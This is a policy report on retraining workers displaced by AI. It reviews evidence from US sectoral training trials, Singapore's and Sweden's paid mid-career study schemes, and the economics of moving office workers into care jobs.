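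*Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022) found no clear rise in average earnings in year 7 at the other three providers. St. Nicks Alliance increased the share of people earning at least $40,000 by 8 percentage points and Towards Employment by 4, but the statistical evidence for both results is weak.

Project QUEST takes longer to raise earnings. Participants spent an average of 23 months in the programme and earned slightly less than the control group during the first two years. By year 6 they were earning 21% more. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* puts the gain in years 9 to 14 at about $6,000 a year and the cost at $14,400 per person, both in 2022 dollars. The gains in the last two years were not statistically significant, and the trial covered only one city.

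Year Up had the largest effect. Arnold Ventures reports that in the seventh year, people offered a place earned $35,589 on average and the control group earned $27,338. It also reports that the programme cost about $28,290 per person, but employers paid $16,700 of that in return for interns. *Benefits That Last* (Fein and Dastrup, 2022) estimates that each dollar spent returned $2.46 to society over seven years. Year Up achieved gains at almost all of its eight sites, so its success is less likely than Per Scholas's to depend on one unusually good local team.

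Newer programmes have a mixed record. Katz and colleagues report that a manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year, while health-care programmes in San Diego and Seattle produced no detectable gain within three years. The two health-care programmes offered little beyond the training that people in the control group found for themselves, and they seem to have prepared people for lower-paid jobs than Project QUEST did.

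### Why earnings rose

In WorkAdvance, the gain came mainly from better-paid work. Over the second and third years combined, people offered a place earned about $3,900 more than the control group but had earnings in only 0.25 more quarters. For extra work to explain the whole gain, it would have to have paid about $15,700 a quarter, while the control group averaged about $5,800 in the quarters when they worked.

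Katz and colleagues attribute much of the rise in pay to a change of industry. Two years after the lottery, about 45% of the people offered a place had their current or latest job in the target industry, compared with 21% of the control group. How much this helped depended on the industry. Among Per Scholas participants who went into IT, the most common occupation was computer support specialist, which paid about $49,000 on average at the time. At Towards Employment, the most common occupation was personal care aide, which paid $13,000. St. Nicks Alliance also moved people into its target industries, but those industries paid no better than the ones where its other participants worked.

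Certificates probably matter because employers have little reason to teach skills that their rivals also want. A firm that pays for an IT course may lose the worker to a competitor, and a low-paid worker can't easily pay for the course herself. As a result, too few people learn the skill, even when it is worth more than it costs to teach. By the two-year survey, 54% of the Per Scholas group had a certificate relevant to the industry, compared with 8% of the control group.

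Introductions to employers don't seem to be enough without training. Towards Employment and Madison Strategies at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any training. They tended to get low-wage jobs and didn't gain the skills to advance, so both providers largely dropped the approach. Participants were not randomly assigned to it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

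The 2021 paper also took the lasting gains as a sign that employers persistently provide too little training. If the programmes had merely exploited a temporary shortage of skills, the gains should have faded as other people trained for the same jobs. The weaker results for years 9 and 10 at Per Scholas now make a temporary advantage more plausible than it looked in 2021.

### Four rejections for every place

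Only one in five WorkAdvance applicants was eligible and qualified, according to MDRC, because providers selected people to meet employers' requirements. At Per Scholas, 78.5% of those offered a place finished the training. If it accepted applicants at the average rate, about 16 of every 100 applicants would have finished.

Screening can't explain the measured gains by itself, because it took place before the lottery, so the control group had passed the same checks. It may still contribute, because an employer who would normally ignore an applicant without a degree might trust a provider that has already tested her ability and commitment. But the trials didn't measure how the other 80 applicants would have done, so a government that opened the same course to all 100 shouldn't expect the same average gain.

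### Mid-career workers and professionals

Few participants resembled a laid-off professional. Those in the Project QUEST trial had earned an average of $13,323 in the year before they joined, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022). WorkAdvance accepted only people who were unemployed or earning less than $15 an hour, and whose family income was below twice the poverty line. At the 2018 poverty line, the limit for a family of three would have been about $41,600, so a laid-off accountant in such a family whose husband earned $60,000 would not have qualified.

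Age alone doesn't seem to keep workers from benefiting from this training. Six years into the Project QUEST trial, people who joined at 25 to 64 were doing better than those who joined at 18 to 24, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Sectoral Skills Training Programs for Low-Income Workers Can Yield Sustained Earnings*. After 14 years, those who joined at 35 to 64 had gained about $139,000, compared with an average of $54,000 for all participants, according to the San Antonio Report, a local news site. Trade Adjustment Assistance shows the opposite pattern.

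The $139,000 figure could be far off, since the whole trial had only 410 people and their average age was 30. They also started from low pay. A nursing qualification can greatly raise the income of a 45-year-old who has always earned little, but it would do less for a former bank manager.

WorkAdvance participants who had been out of work for one to six months when they joined earned $3,206 more in year 7 than similar people in the control group. Kanengiser and Schaberg found no clear gain for participants who had been employed or out of work for less than a month, but the difference between the two groups' results could be due to chance.

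The 50-year-old clerk who lost a $44,000 job and could soon find another at $36,000 would give up about $10,400 in pay to study full-time for 15 weeks. If training raised her new wage by 13%, the average WorkAdvance gain, she would earn $4,700 more a year and recover the lost pay in just over two years. If she gained the same dollar amount as the participants did, roughly $2,700 a year in today's money, it would take almost four years. A manager who used to earn $90,000 has less to gain, because few jobs open to beginners after 15 weeks of training would pay more than she could earn elsewhere.

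An apprenticeship would reduce the pay workers lose during training, since apprentices earn a wage. None of these trials tested apprenticeships for experienced adults. Year Up's internship comes closest, but it is only for people under 25. Katz and colleagues cite a trial with disadvantaged young people in Uganda, where vocational courses leading to certified skills produced longer-lasting gains than training of the same length inside a firm. This is only indirect evidence about 50-year-old Americans, but it suggests that an apprenticeship should end in a certificate that other employers recognise.

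### When AI can do the new job

Computer support workers mostly answer questions and diagnose faults, which AI models can also do. The Per Scholas trials can't show how this has affected graduates' prospects, because the last participants joined in June 2013 and their tenth year ended only months after ChatGPT came out. For the same reason, AI is unlikely to have caused the fading gains. Researchers are now running a trial at Per Scholas sites outside New York, which could provide more recent evidence.

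Other research gives reasons for concern. Public retraining led to smaller gains among people who entered AI-intensive occupations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the evidence on AI and jobs mixed but warns of considerable displacement in industries that rely on creative and analytical work. Hiring of young people has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and older beginners may face the same problem. But the payroll data sort workers by age, so they don't show whether employers treat a 45-year-old starting on a help desk like a 22-year-old.

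Providers can respond by changing what they teach, as Per Scholas did between its two trials. Its computer-repair trainees of about 2004 earned 35% more than their control group in the second year, and its IT trainees of about 2012 earned 26% more. But a new curriculum doesn't help earlier graduates whose skills have lost value. They would need help after starting work, and this support was the least developed part of WorkAdvance when MDRC reviewed its early progress.

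Employers cover 59% of Year Up's costs, and they have reason to pay only while they want junior staff. A fall in entry-level hiring would therefore reduce the programme's income as well as its graduates' job prospects.

Health care looks safer, but not in every occupation. The Project QUEST trial recruited people interested in medical-records coding as well as nursing. Coders turn clinical notes into standard codes, and AI is much better suited to this text-based work than to bedside care.

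### Obstacles to expansion

The programmes are small compared with the number of people who lose their jobs. MDRC's *How Per Scholas Uses Research-Practice Partnerships to Drive Innovative Program Improvement* reports that Per Scholas had expanded to 17 cities and trained more than 16,000 people in total. That equals about 1.5% of the 1.1 million long-tenured Americans who lose their jobs in a typical year.

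Money is one limit. The roughly $1 billion a year that states receive for dislocated workers would pay for 125,000 training places at $8,000 each, enough for about one in nine of those 1.1 million people, with nothing left for other services. Many organisations are willing to try, and more than 500 applied for the 25 to 30 grants in the federal Good Jobs Challenge, according to Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver*.

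These programmes are hard to run well. Some WorkAdvance providers needed more than a year to set up all the services. Madison Strategies later dropped all but two of the courses it had taught during the trial, after learning that many didn't suit the jobs available in Tulsa. Project QUEST is one of four contractors running Ready to Work, a taxpayer-funded San Antonio city scheme that has struggled, according to the San Antonio Report.

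A larger programme might also have to accept people whom providers now reject. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the training would still work for them. Madison Strategies and Towards Employment have since created preparatory courses for applicants who aren't ready. These courses may be safer than lowering the entry standard, but they add time and cost.

Expansion could also crowd out other jobseekers. In a French trial of job-search help, this effect was substantial where unemployment was high but not where it was low. Sector-based training should cause less crowding out, because providers look for industries with unfilled vacancies and teach skills that employers struggle to find. But a national programme could send so many people into the same few occupations that wages there would fall. Industries short of staff would also be hardest to find in a downturn.

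## Paid study for mid-career workers in Singapore and Sweden

Most of the American programmes described so far start after a layoff, and people who enrol live on savings or unemployment benefits. Singapore and Sweden pay experienced workers part of their former wage while they study, and workers can claim the money before anyone has dismissed them. This addresses the largest cost of retraining in mid-career, which is usually the lost pay rather than the fees. (A Singapore dollar is worth roughly 80 US cents, and a Swedish krona, or SEK, roughly 10.)

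### Singapore: half pay while studying

SkillsFuture is Singapore's national programme for adult learning. Citizens aged 40 or over get a S$4,000 credit towards fees for selected courses with good job prospects, according to Temasek Polytechnic's *Investing in Yourself*. They can also get a larger subsidy for a full-time diploma, even if they already have a qualification, according to Coursemology's *Additional SkillsFuture Credit (Mid-Career Support)*.

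Since April 2025, a monthly training allowance in Singapore has helped with living costs. For full-time study, the Ministry of Education (2025) sets it at half the person's average income over the latest 12 months, with a minimum of S$300 and a maximum of S$3,000 a month. Anyone who earned more than S$6,000 a month therefore gets less than half of that income. The allowance covers approved courses, from career-transition programmes to bachelor's degrees, and each person can draw it for up to 24 months in their lifetime.

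Since March 2026, people in Singapore who study part-time while keeping their jobs have been able to claim a flat S$300 a month, according to SMU Academy, the adult-education arm of Singapore Management University. SkillsFuture Singapore's *Terms and Conditions for SkillsFuture Mid-Career Training Allowance (For Applicants)* require them to have worked at some point in the previous 12 months. Another scheme pays up to S$18,000 a year to people aged 30 or over who earn no more than S$3,000 a month, according to HRD's *Singapore offering employees up to $18,000 for long-term upskilling*.

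Under Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, an employer hires someone from another occupation and then trains them, which reverses the usual order. The state pays the employer part of the wage during the training. The worker knows which job the training is for, but first has to find an employer willing to hire them.

### Sweden: a study grant and the job security councils

Sweden's transition study grant came out of a job-protection deal that gave employers more freedom to depart from the last-in, first-out rule when making people redundant, and workers more help changing occupation. The government introduced the grant in October 2022, and CSN, the national student-aid agency, runs it.

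Applicants for Sweden's study grant must be aged 27 to 63 and have worked for at least eight of the last 14 years and 12 of the last 24 months, averaging at least 16 hours a week, according to *Fler får studiestöd för att skola om sig* (Kollega, 2026), an article in a trade union magazine. The grant replaces 80% of previous pay, up to a weekly cap. *24 000 kronor för att byta yrke* (Habbe, 2026) puts the cap at SEK 5,995 for 2027. People reach it at a salary of about SEK 32,500 a month. Recipients can also take out a state loan to cover the remaining gap in their income.

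The grant lasts for at most 44 weeks of full-time study. People under 40 can't use it for a course longer than 80 weeks. Older students can use it for a course of any length, but a 45-year-old who starts a three-year degree still has to support herself for most of it. The course must also be likely to strengthen the student's position in the labour market, and CSN asks the student's job security council for an opinion on that.

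Employers and unions jointly run Sweden's job security councils under collective agreements, and employers pay for them. One council, TRR, covers salaried staff in private firms, while Omställningsfonden covers local and regional government staff. The councils traditionally gave people who had lost their jobs a personal adviser, job-search help and short courses. They now also advise people who are still employed, and a public body does similar work for those outside the agreements.

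Some councils also top up the state grant. For private-sector workers under the main agreement, the top-up brings the total to 80% of pay up to SEK 32,542 a month, plus 65% of pay between that level and about SEK 66,500 (Fredriksson and Seim, 2024, *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?*).

### Ten months of study in each country

Suppose a 45-year-old office worker studies full-time for ten months, or about 43 weeks. In Singapore, she earned S$5,000 a month before the course, and the college charges her S$4,000 after subsidies. In Sweden, she earned SEK 37,000 a month, close to the average for recipients of the grant, and the course is free.

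| | Singapore | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the state while studying | S$2,500 a month (50% of pay) | About SEK 26,000 a month before tax (70% of pay) |
| Lost pay that the state doesn't replace | S$25,000 | SEK 112,000 |
| Fees she pays herself | None, because the credit covers them | None |
| Public bill, excluding the cost of teaching | S$29,000 | About SEK 284,000 |

The Swedish cost includes pension contributions, which add about a tenth to the grant. It excludes both the tax she would have paid on her salary and the tax she pays on the grant. A top-up from her council would bring her income to about SEK 28,900 a month, or 78% of her old pay.

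Better-paid workers depend much more on the top-up. A Swedish manager on SEK 60,000 a month would get 43% of her pay from the state alone but about 73% with the top-up. A manager in Singapore who earned S$10,000 a month would get 30% of that. A low ceiling on the state payment could therefore put many AI-exposed workers off studying, because they tend to be better paid.

Most Swedish recipients study for less than ten months in a year. CSN's *Studiestödet 2025* (2026) reports that 20,900 people received a total of about SEK 2 billion in grants in 2025. The average was roughly SEK 96,000 each, enough for 17 weeks at the maximum rate. Many studied part-time.

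### Slow decisions and unspent money

The evidence on results comes mainly from Sweden. The first people to draw Singapore's allowance for a full year finished only in spring 2026, too recently for anyone to measure lasting effects on their pay.

Sweden's grant got off to a poor start. CSN had little time to prepare and no adequate computer system, and the rules were complicated. Many applicants didn't qualify, often because they had chosen a course that was too long or too short. Only 15% of applicants in the first round succeeded.

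The delays then caused refusals. CSN's *Erfarenheter av omställningsstudiestöd* (2025) examined a sample of 800 people whose applications had failed in the second round, which opened in April 2023. Of these, 19% had already taken other student aid and 16% had never registered for the course. Both can happen when a decision arrives after the course has begun. Applicants aged 40 or over were more than twice as likely as younger ones to fail because they hadn't registered. Experienced workers with mortgages can't easily give up their salaries without knowing whether they will get a grant.

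The most common reason for refusal in that round was that the money for public-sector workers had run out. CSN must divide the budget between private- and public-sector workers according to their shares of the workforce, and it can't move money between them. The round opened on 1 April, and CSN could fund only public-sector workers who applied by 2 April. Private-sector money was left over that year.

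CSN's *Budgetunderlag 2027–2029* reports that most applicants now get an answer before their course starts, though staff still do much of the processing by hand. The number of recipients rose from 5,200 in 2023 to 12,400 in 2024 and 20,900 in 2025. By October 2026, 63% of that year's applicants had been successful.

Even so, CSN expects to spend only SEK 3.5 billion of its SEK 7.3 billion budget for 2026. Kollega attributes the underspending to refusals, while the head of Omställningsfonden told Swedish media that too few people know about the grant. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because spending would have reached only about SEK 5.6 billion if CSN had approved every application at the same average cost.

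At the cost in the example, the SEK 7.3 billion budget would pay for only about 25,700 people to study for ten months, or roughly one Swedish worker in 200.

### Who applies, and who gets the grant

The grant reaches people in mid-career. In 2025, seven in ten recipients were 40 or older, and 65% were women. About 44% came from the public sector, which employs only a third of the workforce. Most recipients took courses above upper-secondary level, and slightly more chose higher vocational colleges than universities.

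The programme has been less successful at reaching people whose jobs are at risk. Fredriksson and Seim studied the first two application rounds, using records for workers aged 30 to 55 with steady earnings. About 0.4% of these workers applied. The rate was 0.7 percentage points lower in the occupations most threatened by AI than in the least threatened ones, a gap larger than the average application rate. They found no clear link between application rates and the risk from older kinds of automation.

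The measure of AI risk comes from patents and predates ChatGPT, so it may rank office jobs differently from newer measures. People may also have been unaware of the risk to their jobs in 2022 and 2023, so a programmer who felt secure then might apply now.

Fredriksson and Seim also estimated each person's risk of unemployment from their pay, time in the job, age, sex, education and industry. People at higher estimated risk were more likely to apply but less likely to be approved. A worker whose risk was 5 percentage points higher was 12 percentage points less likely to be approved.

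The application process helps explain this. CSN handles applications in the order they arrive, and highly educated people tend to apply as soon as a round opens. Applications with an opinion from a job security council were also 68.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those without one, and workers at high risk were less likely to have one. This may partly reflect who has good contact with a council, since councils seldom object to a course. CSN found that 87% of their opinions were positive and 2% negative.

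The size of the grant also affects how many workers apply. The likelihood of applying rose with pay up to the pay ceiling, where the state grant stops rising, and fell above it. From that change, Fredriksson and Seim estimate that cutting the grant by 10% would reduce applications by 19%. The same drop appeared among private-sector workers, even though many of them could get a top-up, which many apparently didn't know about.

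### Would they have studied anyway?

The most serious objection to the grant is that it goes to people who would have studied anyway. When CSN asked 2023 recipients whether they would have studied without it, only 33% said no or probably not.

That makes each additional student expensive. CSN paid about SEK 500 million in grants in 2023 and saved about SEK 83 million on ordinary student aid, for a net cost of about SEK 417 million. A third of recipients would not otherwise have studied. Dividing the net cost by their number gives about SEK 243,000 per additional student, compared with an average grant of SEK 96,000.

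Fredriksson and Seim reach an even harsher conclusion, that the grant mainly paid for study that would have taken place without it. They compared successful and unsuccessful applicants, who had similar employment before they applied. Once the courses began, the share with any earnings fell by about the same amount in both groups, from which Fredriksson and Seim infer that refused applicants left work to study just as often.

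The comparison between successful and refused applicants probably understates what a well-run grant could do. Some applicants were refused because they were already studying on ordinary student aid, which makes the refused group look more willing to study without the grant. Many successful applicants also had to start studying before they knew whether they would get the money, which limited the grant's influence on their decision. Finally, the share of people with any earnings doesn't show whether they studied part-time while working.

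The survey has the opposite weakness, since recipients may exaggerate how much they needed the grant. It also left out people who gave up because the decision came too late. Both results come from the period of long delays, so comparing people who applied in 2025 or later would be more useful. Substantial deadweight seems likely, but there is no good estimate of its current size.

### Progress on the course and pay afterwards

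At universities, recipients who met the grant's work-history rules passed about 90% of the credits they registered for in 2023, compared with 86.5% among students with similar work histories on ordinary aid. The gap remained after CSN adjusted for other differences between the students. The grant may have let recipients do less paid work while studying, though they may also have been more motivated. The figures exclude the vocational colleges and don't show how many recipients eventually finished a degree.

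The grant's effect on recipients' pay is much less certain. Those who had finished studying by the time of CSN's 2025 report earned 6.3% less in real terms than before they started. Swedish employees in general lost slightly more over the period because prices rose faster than wages. Slightly more than half of those known to have finished had changed industry. These are monitoring figures for a small group over a short time, so they can't show whether the grant raised earnings. Fredriksson and Seim could follow applicants for a year at most, which is also too short to tell, since American trainees often took two years or more to benefit.

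In its 2021 response to the proposal, IFAU, the Swedish government's institute for evaluating labour market policy, warned that paid leave could harm some workers, pointing to an earlier leave scheme whose participants risked lower pay later. It also feared that the grant would draw people with scarce skills out of work. It wanted to limit support to people retraining for shortage occupations or at risk of unemployment.

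### Aiming the money at people at risk

Fredriksson and Seim would either restrict the grant to people who have received notice of redundancy or replace much of it with better loans for older students. The first option would cut deadweight, but workers could no longer use the grant to leave a declining occupation before they receive notice. Loans cost the state less, but it is hard to persuade a 55-year-old to borrow with ten years left to repay. Older recipients already borrow less often than younger ones.

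They also suggest ranking applicants by their risk of unemployment. That would have helped in 2023, when money for public-sector workers ran out, but it would achieve little in 2026, when there is enough for everyone who qualifies. Paying a higher rate to workers at risk looks more promising now. If these workers responded to the size of the grant as strongly as workers near the pay ceiling did, a 10% larger grant would bring in about 19% more applications from them.

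Any such change would face disagreement about the grant's purpose. Hjortsberg (2025), in *Omställningsstudiestödet*, describes how CSN took "strengthen" to mean improving on the worker's present position. The unions and employers who negotiated the scheme stressed individual free choice. Free choice lets people act on what they know about their own jobs, but it also favours those confident about education.

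### What other countries could copy

Singapore's allowance would be the easiest part to copy. It requires income records, a list of worthwhile courses and an agency that can pay people on time. The United States has the income records but would need better information on which courses work.

At half of her former $44,000 salary, the allowance would give the 50-year-old American clerk about $9,200 over her five-month course, cutting her loss from $15,000 to $5,800. If study raised her pay as much as it did for Ohio's community college students, she would recover that in under three years instead of nearly seven. The course would be no better value overall, because taxpayers would pay the other $9,200. If a tenth of the 1.1 million long-tenured Americans displaced in a typical year studied for ten months on the same monthly allowance, the total cost of the allowances would be about $2 billion,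 twice what states now receive for all dislocated workers.

A government worried about deadweight could open applications when an employer announces layoffs. Large American employers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so some people could enrol before their pay stops, but only if the agency decided on applications within weeks. In the first two years of Sweden's scheme, many older workers dropped out when decisions took longer.

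Job security councils are much harder to copy, because they depend on employers and unions that already negotiate for most of the workforce. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes strengthening both unions and support for the unemployed. Unions and other worker organisations certified by the government would run "worker choice" funds alongside the state unemployment systems. Each worker could direct her payroll contributions to one of these funds, which would pay her benefits if she lost her job and help her retrain or find work. Workers who feared losing their jobs could also use the retraining.

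The model is the "Ghent system" of northern Europe, in which unions help administer unemployment benefits and gain members as a result. *Solidarity Insurance*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, describes benefits that would replace 60% of previous wages for at least six months, with an extra layer for people displaced by AI, paid for by a tax on AI platforms. Employers' average payroll cost for unemployment insurance might rise from about 0.6% of wages to about 2% in normal times, or from $360 to $1,200 a year for a worker earning $60,000.

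Hertel-Fernandez argues that unions know what workers need and can steer them towards well-paid jobs. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his proposal, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. Ideally, Congress would pass a law to create the funds. PERI also suggests that a sympathetic administration could reinterpret the Social Security Act to let states delegate the work to unions, though a later administration could reverse that.

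An important difference from the Swedish councils is that employers would help pay for the proposed funds without helping to run them. Swedish employers share control of the councils, so they have a reason to cooperate when they plan redundancies. American employers might see the funds as a way for unions to recruit members, which is partly what Hertel-Fernandez intends. The funds would also need a fair way to share costs with the state systems. If workers in unstable industries joined the union funds while those in secure jobs stayed with the state, contributions alone wouldn't cover the union funds' benefits, and the state would have to make up the difference.

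## More care jobs: public funding, pay and who takes them

Paid study helps only if someone will hire the student afterwards. Proposals for displaced workers often suggest care jobs, which involve looking after children or older, sick or disabled people.

### Why care is the usual candidate

The American population is ageing, and older people need more help. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that private health care and social assistance will gain 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, about 37% of all new jobs. It also forecasts that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, the most of any occupational group.

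Much of the work is also physical. An aide helps people wash, dress and get out of bed, and often cooks and shops for them. CareerFitter, a commercial careers site, gives home health aides an AI exposure score of 0.08 out of 1, compared with a midpoint of 0.36 for 923 occupations. But it also counts about a third of an aide's tasks as record-keeping, administration or physical work that robots might take over within ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that low exposure doesn't make an occupation safe. Some of the measures behind the categories assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023.

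Governments can create care jobs more directly than most other kinds because they pay for much of the work. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people on low incomes, funds more than half of US long-term care. If a state pays for more hours of home care, agencies have to hire more aides. The number of jobs depends on how much care legislators fund as well as on how many people need it.

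The projected growth in care is more dependable than the projected fall in office work, because ageing is fairly easy to forecast. The projections assume full employment and technological progress at its historical pace. The Bureau says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. In that case, many more than 752,100 office workers could need new jobs.

### Most of the new jobs are low-paid

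Home health and personal care aides will gain 847,300 jobs over the decade, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Registered nurses will gain 194,700, according to WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook*. The table also includes pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies* and details of practical nursing from its *Licensed Practical and Licensed Vocational Nurses*.

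| Occupation | Usual preparation | Median pay, May 2025 | New jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health or personal care aide | Short training on the job | $35,800 | 847,300 |
| Nursing assistant | State-approved course and exam | $42,260 | 39,000 |
| Licensed practical nurse (basic nursing under supervision) | Course of about a year, then a licence | $64,400 | 19,700 |
| Registered nurse | Two- to four-year degree, then a licence | $97,550 | 194,700 |

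Aides account for 77% of the growth in these four occupations and earn the least. Their median pay is 30% below the $50,980 median for all American workers.

There are many more openings for aides than job growth alone would create. A company press release in the Washington City Paper cites an official projection of 760,500 openings a year. Only about 85,000 of those would be new jobs. The rest arise because aides retire, leave work or change occupation. So many openings make the job easy to get, but the turnover suggests that many people don't want to stay in it.

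Care work can be hard on an older body. Aides lift and turn clients, risk back injuries and sometimes face violent behaviour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. Many work evenings and weekends. A 55-year-old who has spent 30 years at a desk may not be able to do this work full-time until retirement.

### What an office worker on $55,000 would gain or lose

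Suppose a 50-year-old loses an office job that paid $55,000 and expects to work until 65. She could start as an aide almost immediately, study for a year to become a licensed practical nurse, or study for three years to become a registered nurse. The three years cover the science courses that many nursing schools require first and then a two-year degree. A two-year degree is enough for about 62% of registered nursing jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

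The table shows her total pay over 15 years, with future pay discounted at 5% a year, if she earns nothing while studying and the median wage afterwards. The totals exclude fees.

| Route | Years without pay | Pay afterwards | 15-year total | Compared with the old job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old job, had it lasted | 0 | $55,000 | $599,000 | – |
| Home care aide | 0 | $35,800 | $390,000 | −$209,000 |
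| Licensed practical nurse | 1 | $64,400 | $637,000 | +$38,000 |
| Registered nurse | 3 | $97,550 | $784,000 | +$185,000 |

Becoming an aide costs her more than a third of her future pay. The Brookings version of wage insurance would cover half the gap between her old and new pay for two years. She would receive $9,600 a year, and the two years of payments would make up only about 9% of the loss.

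Nursing looks much better, even at 50, but the totals are probably too high because new nurses usually earn less than the median. If she earned $80,000 as a registered nurse, her gain over the old job would fall from $185,000 to about $44,000. If she earned $49,740 as a practical nurse, the 10th-percentile wage, she would end up $107,000 behind. She would also have to finish the course and pass the licensing exam, and many people in training programmes drop out.

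The bigger obstacle is living for three years without a wage. Sweden's study grant would last for most of a practical nursing course but only about a third of the three-year route, and the American retraining voucher pays no living costs. Without outside support, people with savings or a working partner can afford to become nurses, and others are more likely to become aides.

### Who moves into care after a layoff

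Some displaced workers already move into care work. Nursing was a common choice of training under Trade Adjustment Assistance, and health care accounted for much of the gain among Ohio's returning students. But nursing made up only about a tenth of the jobs that trainees in the main federal programme entered.

These people chose care work, and most had support for their training, so their results don't show how a worker would do if care were the only work available.

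Losing a job seems to make men more willing to enter female-dominated occupations, though economists and journalists often doubt that men will take care jobs. Women made up 88.6% of licensed practical nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Licensed practical & licensed vocational nurses*. Yavorsky and Dill (2020), in *Unemployment and men's entrance into female-dominated jobs*, found that American men from male-dominated or mixed occupations were more likely to enter a female-dominated one after a spell of unemployment. But that category also includes jobs outside care, such as clerical work, which AI threatens.

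Men's reluctance to take care jobs mattered a great deal when the displaced workers were machinists, but it matters less for clerical workers, who are mostly women. Pay may deter many men as much as the association of care with women does. Truck driving takes far less training than nursing and pays considerably more than work as an aide. A laid-off programmer who earned $120,000 would earn nearly a fifth less even as a registered nurse on the median wage.

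Age seems to be less of a barrier, at least in nursing. The average licensed practical nurse is 43, so a newcomer in her forties would have many colleagues her own age.

### What happens when care pays more

Higher pay would make care work more attractive to displaced workers, but employers might then hire fewer of them. The best-known American evidence is *Worker Earnings, Service Quality, and Firm Profitability* (Ruffini, 2024), which used minimum wage increases to test how higher pay affected nursing home staff and residents.

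In the 2020 version of the paper, Ruffini reports that a 10% rise in the minimum wage raised the earnings of low-skilled nursing home workers by 1 to 2%. Fewer of these workers left, and more new staff stayed. A summary by Giving Compass, a philanthropy website, adds that such a rise would prevent at least 15,000 deaths and reduce inspection violations by 1 to 2%. Savings on treating pressure ulcers alone would offset up to half of the extra wage bill. Care may have improved partly because staff who stay get to know their residents.

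Profits didn't fall noticeably, because nursing homes attracted more residents who could afford to pay and charged them more. This limits how widely the result applies. A home care agency whose clients all rely on Medicaid can't raise its prices when wages go up. Nursing homes also can't all attract richer residents at once, and people on Medicaid might find it harder to get a place.

The pay raises were also tiny compared with the gap facing an office worker. For a nursing assistant earning $42,260, a 1 to 2% raise is worth between $420 and $850 a year. Matching the office worker's old $55,000 salary would take a 30% raise, far more than the study tested.

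Other research on how employers respond to higher wages is less encouraging. *Factor Substitution in Nursing Homes* (Cawley, Grabowski and Hirth, 2006) found that American homes facing higher wages used less labour and that some aspects of care got worse. After Britain raised its minimum wage in 2015 and 2016, the number of care home workers didn't fall, but weekly hours did in some homes. If hours fall, a higher hourly wage adds less to a worker's annual pay.

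States can avoid part of this problem by supplying the money themselves. Under a wage pass-through, a state increases its Medicaid payments to care providers on condition that they spend the increase on staff pay. *The Effect of Medicaid Wage Pass-Through Programs on the Wages of Direct Care Workers* (Baughman and Smith, 2010) studied nursing, home health and personal care aides around 2000. After states introduced pass-throughs, workers there earned up to 12% more per hour than workers elsewhere. That is the top of a range of estimates, and states that adopt pass-throughs may differ from others in ways that also affect pay. A 12% rise would raise an aide's pay from $35,800 to about $40,100.

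The Biden administration adopted a stricter version in 2024. From 2030, providers of certain home care services would have to spend at least 80% of their Medicaid payments on pay for care workers. The long delay left later administrations time to withdraw the rule. A fixed share also does little to raise wages if the Medicaid payment itself is low.

Staff shortages have raised pay too. Nursing homes lost about 221,000 workers during the pandemic, according to the trade publication McKnight's. In 2018, nursing assistants in nursing homes earned a median of $13.38 an hour, according to *Impacts of Minimum Wage Increases on Nursing Homes*, a report from ASPE, the federal health department's research office. By May 2025 the median was about $20.70, up 54%, while consumer prices rose by less than 30%. A large inflow of displaced office workers would ease the shortage, which could slow or reverse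 these gains and hurt both existing care workers and the newcomers.

### Why higher pay needs public money

Care is expensive to improve because workers can't do it much faster without doing it worse. An aide who takes 40 minutes to help someone bathe and dress can't do it as well in 20. A factory, by contrast, can buy better machines, make more goods per worker and pay higher wages out of the extra sales. AI tools may cut the time nurses spend on paperwork, but they save less time in jobs that consist mostly of hands-on help.

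Wages in care have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or workers leave. If other employers raise pay by 2% a year and care providers match them, an hour of care costs 22% more after ten years, although the client gets the same hour. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it isn't a sign of waste. A country that grows richer through productivity in other industries can afford the rising cost, but it has to pay for it through fees or taxes.

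AI could raise or lower the cost of care. If it makes the remaining office workers much more productive and better paid, care providers will have to compete with those wages. If it puts many office workers out of work, providers will find staff more easily and can pay less.

The official projections imply that about 4.7 million aides were employed in 2025. Raising pay for all of them from $35,800 to $55,000 would cost up to $90 billion a year before payroll taxes. Matching nursing assistants' pay would cost up to $30 billion. Both figures are upper limits because they treat every aide as full-time.

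Federal policy is moving the other way. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the July 2025 budget law would reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years. Much of the reduction comes from fewer people having coverage, so it won't all fall on long-term care. But states that lose federal money have to find savings, and home care is vulnerable because federal law lets states limit most of it but requires them to cover nursing homes. Nursing homes already complain that Medicaid pays them less than care costs. According to the official job outlook for nursing assistants, financial pressure might lead some homes to close or cut staff.

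### Casar's bill to fund jobs with an AI tax

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House in August 2026. The bill would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs in child care, elder care, housing, infrastructure and other fields, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It is modeled on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression.

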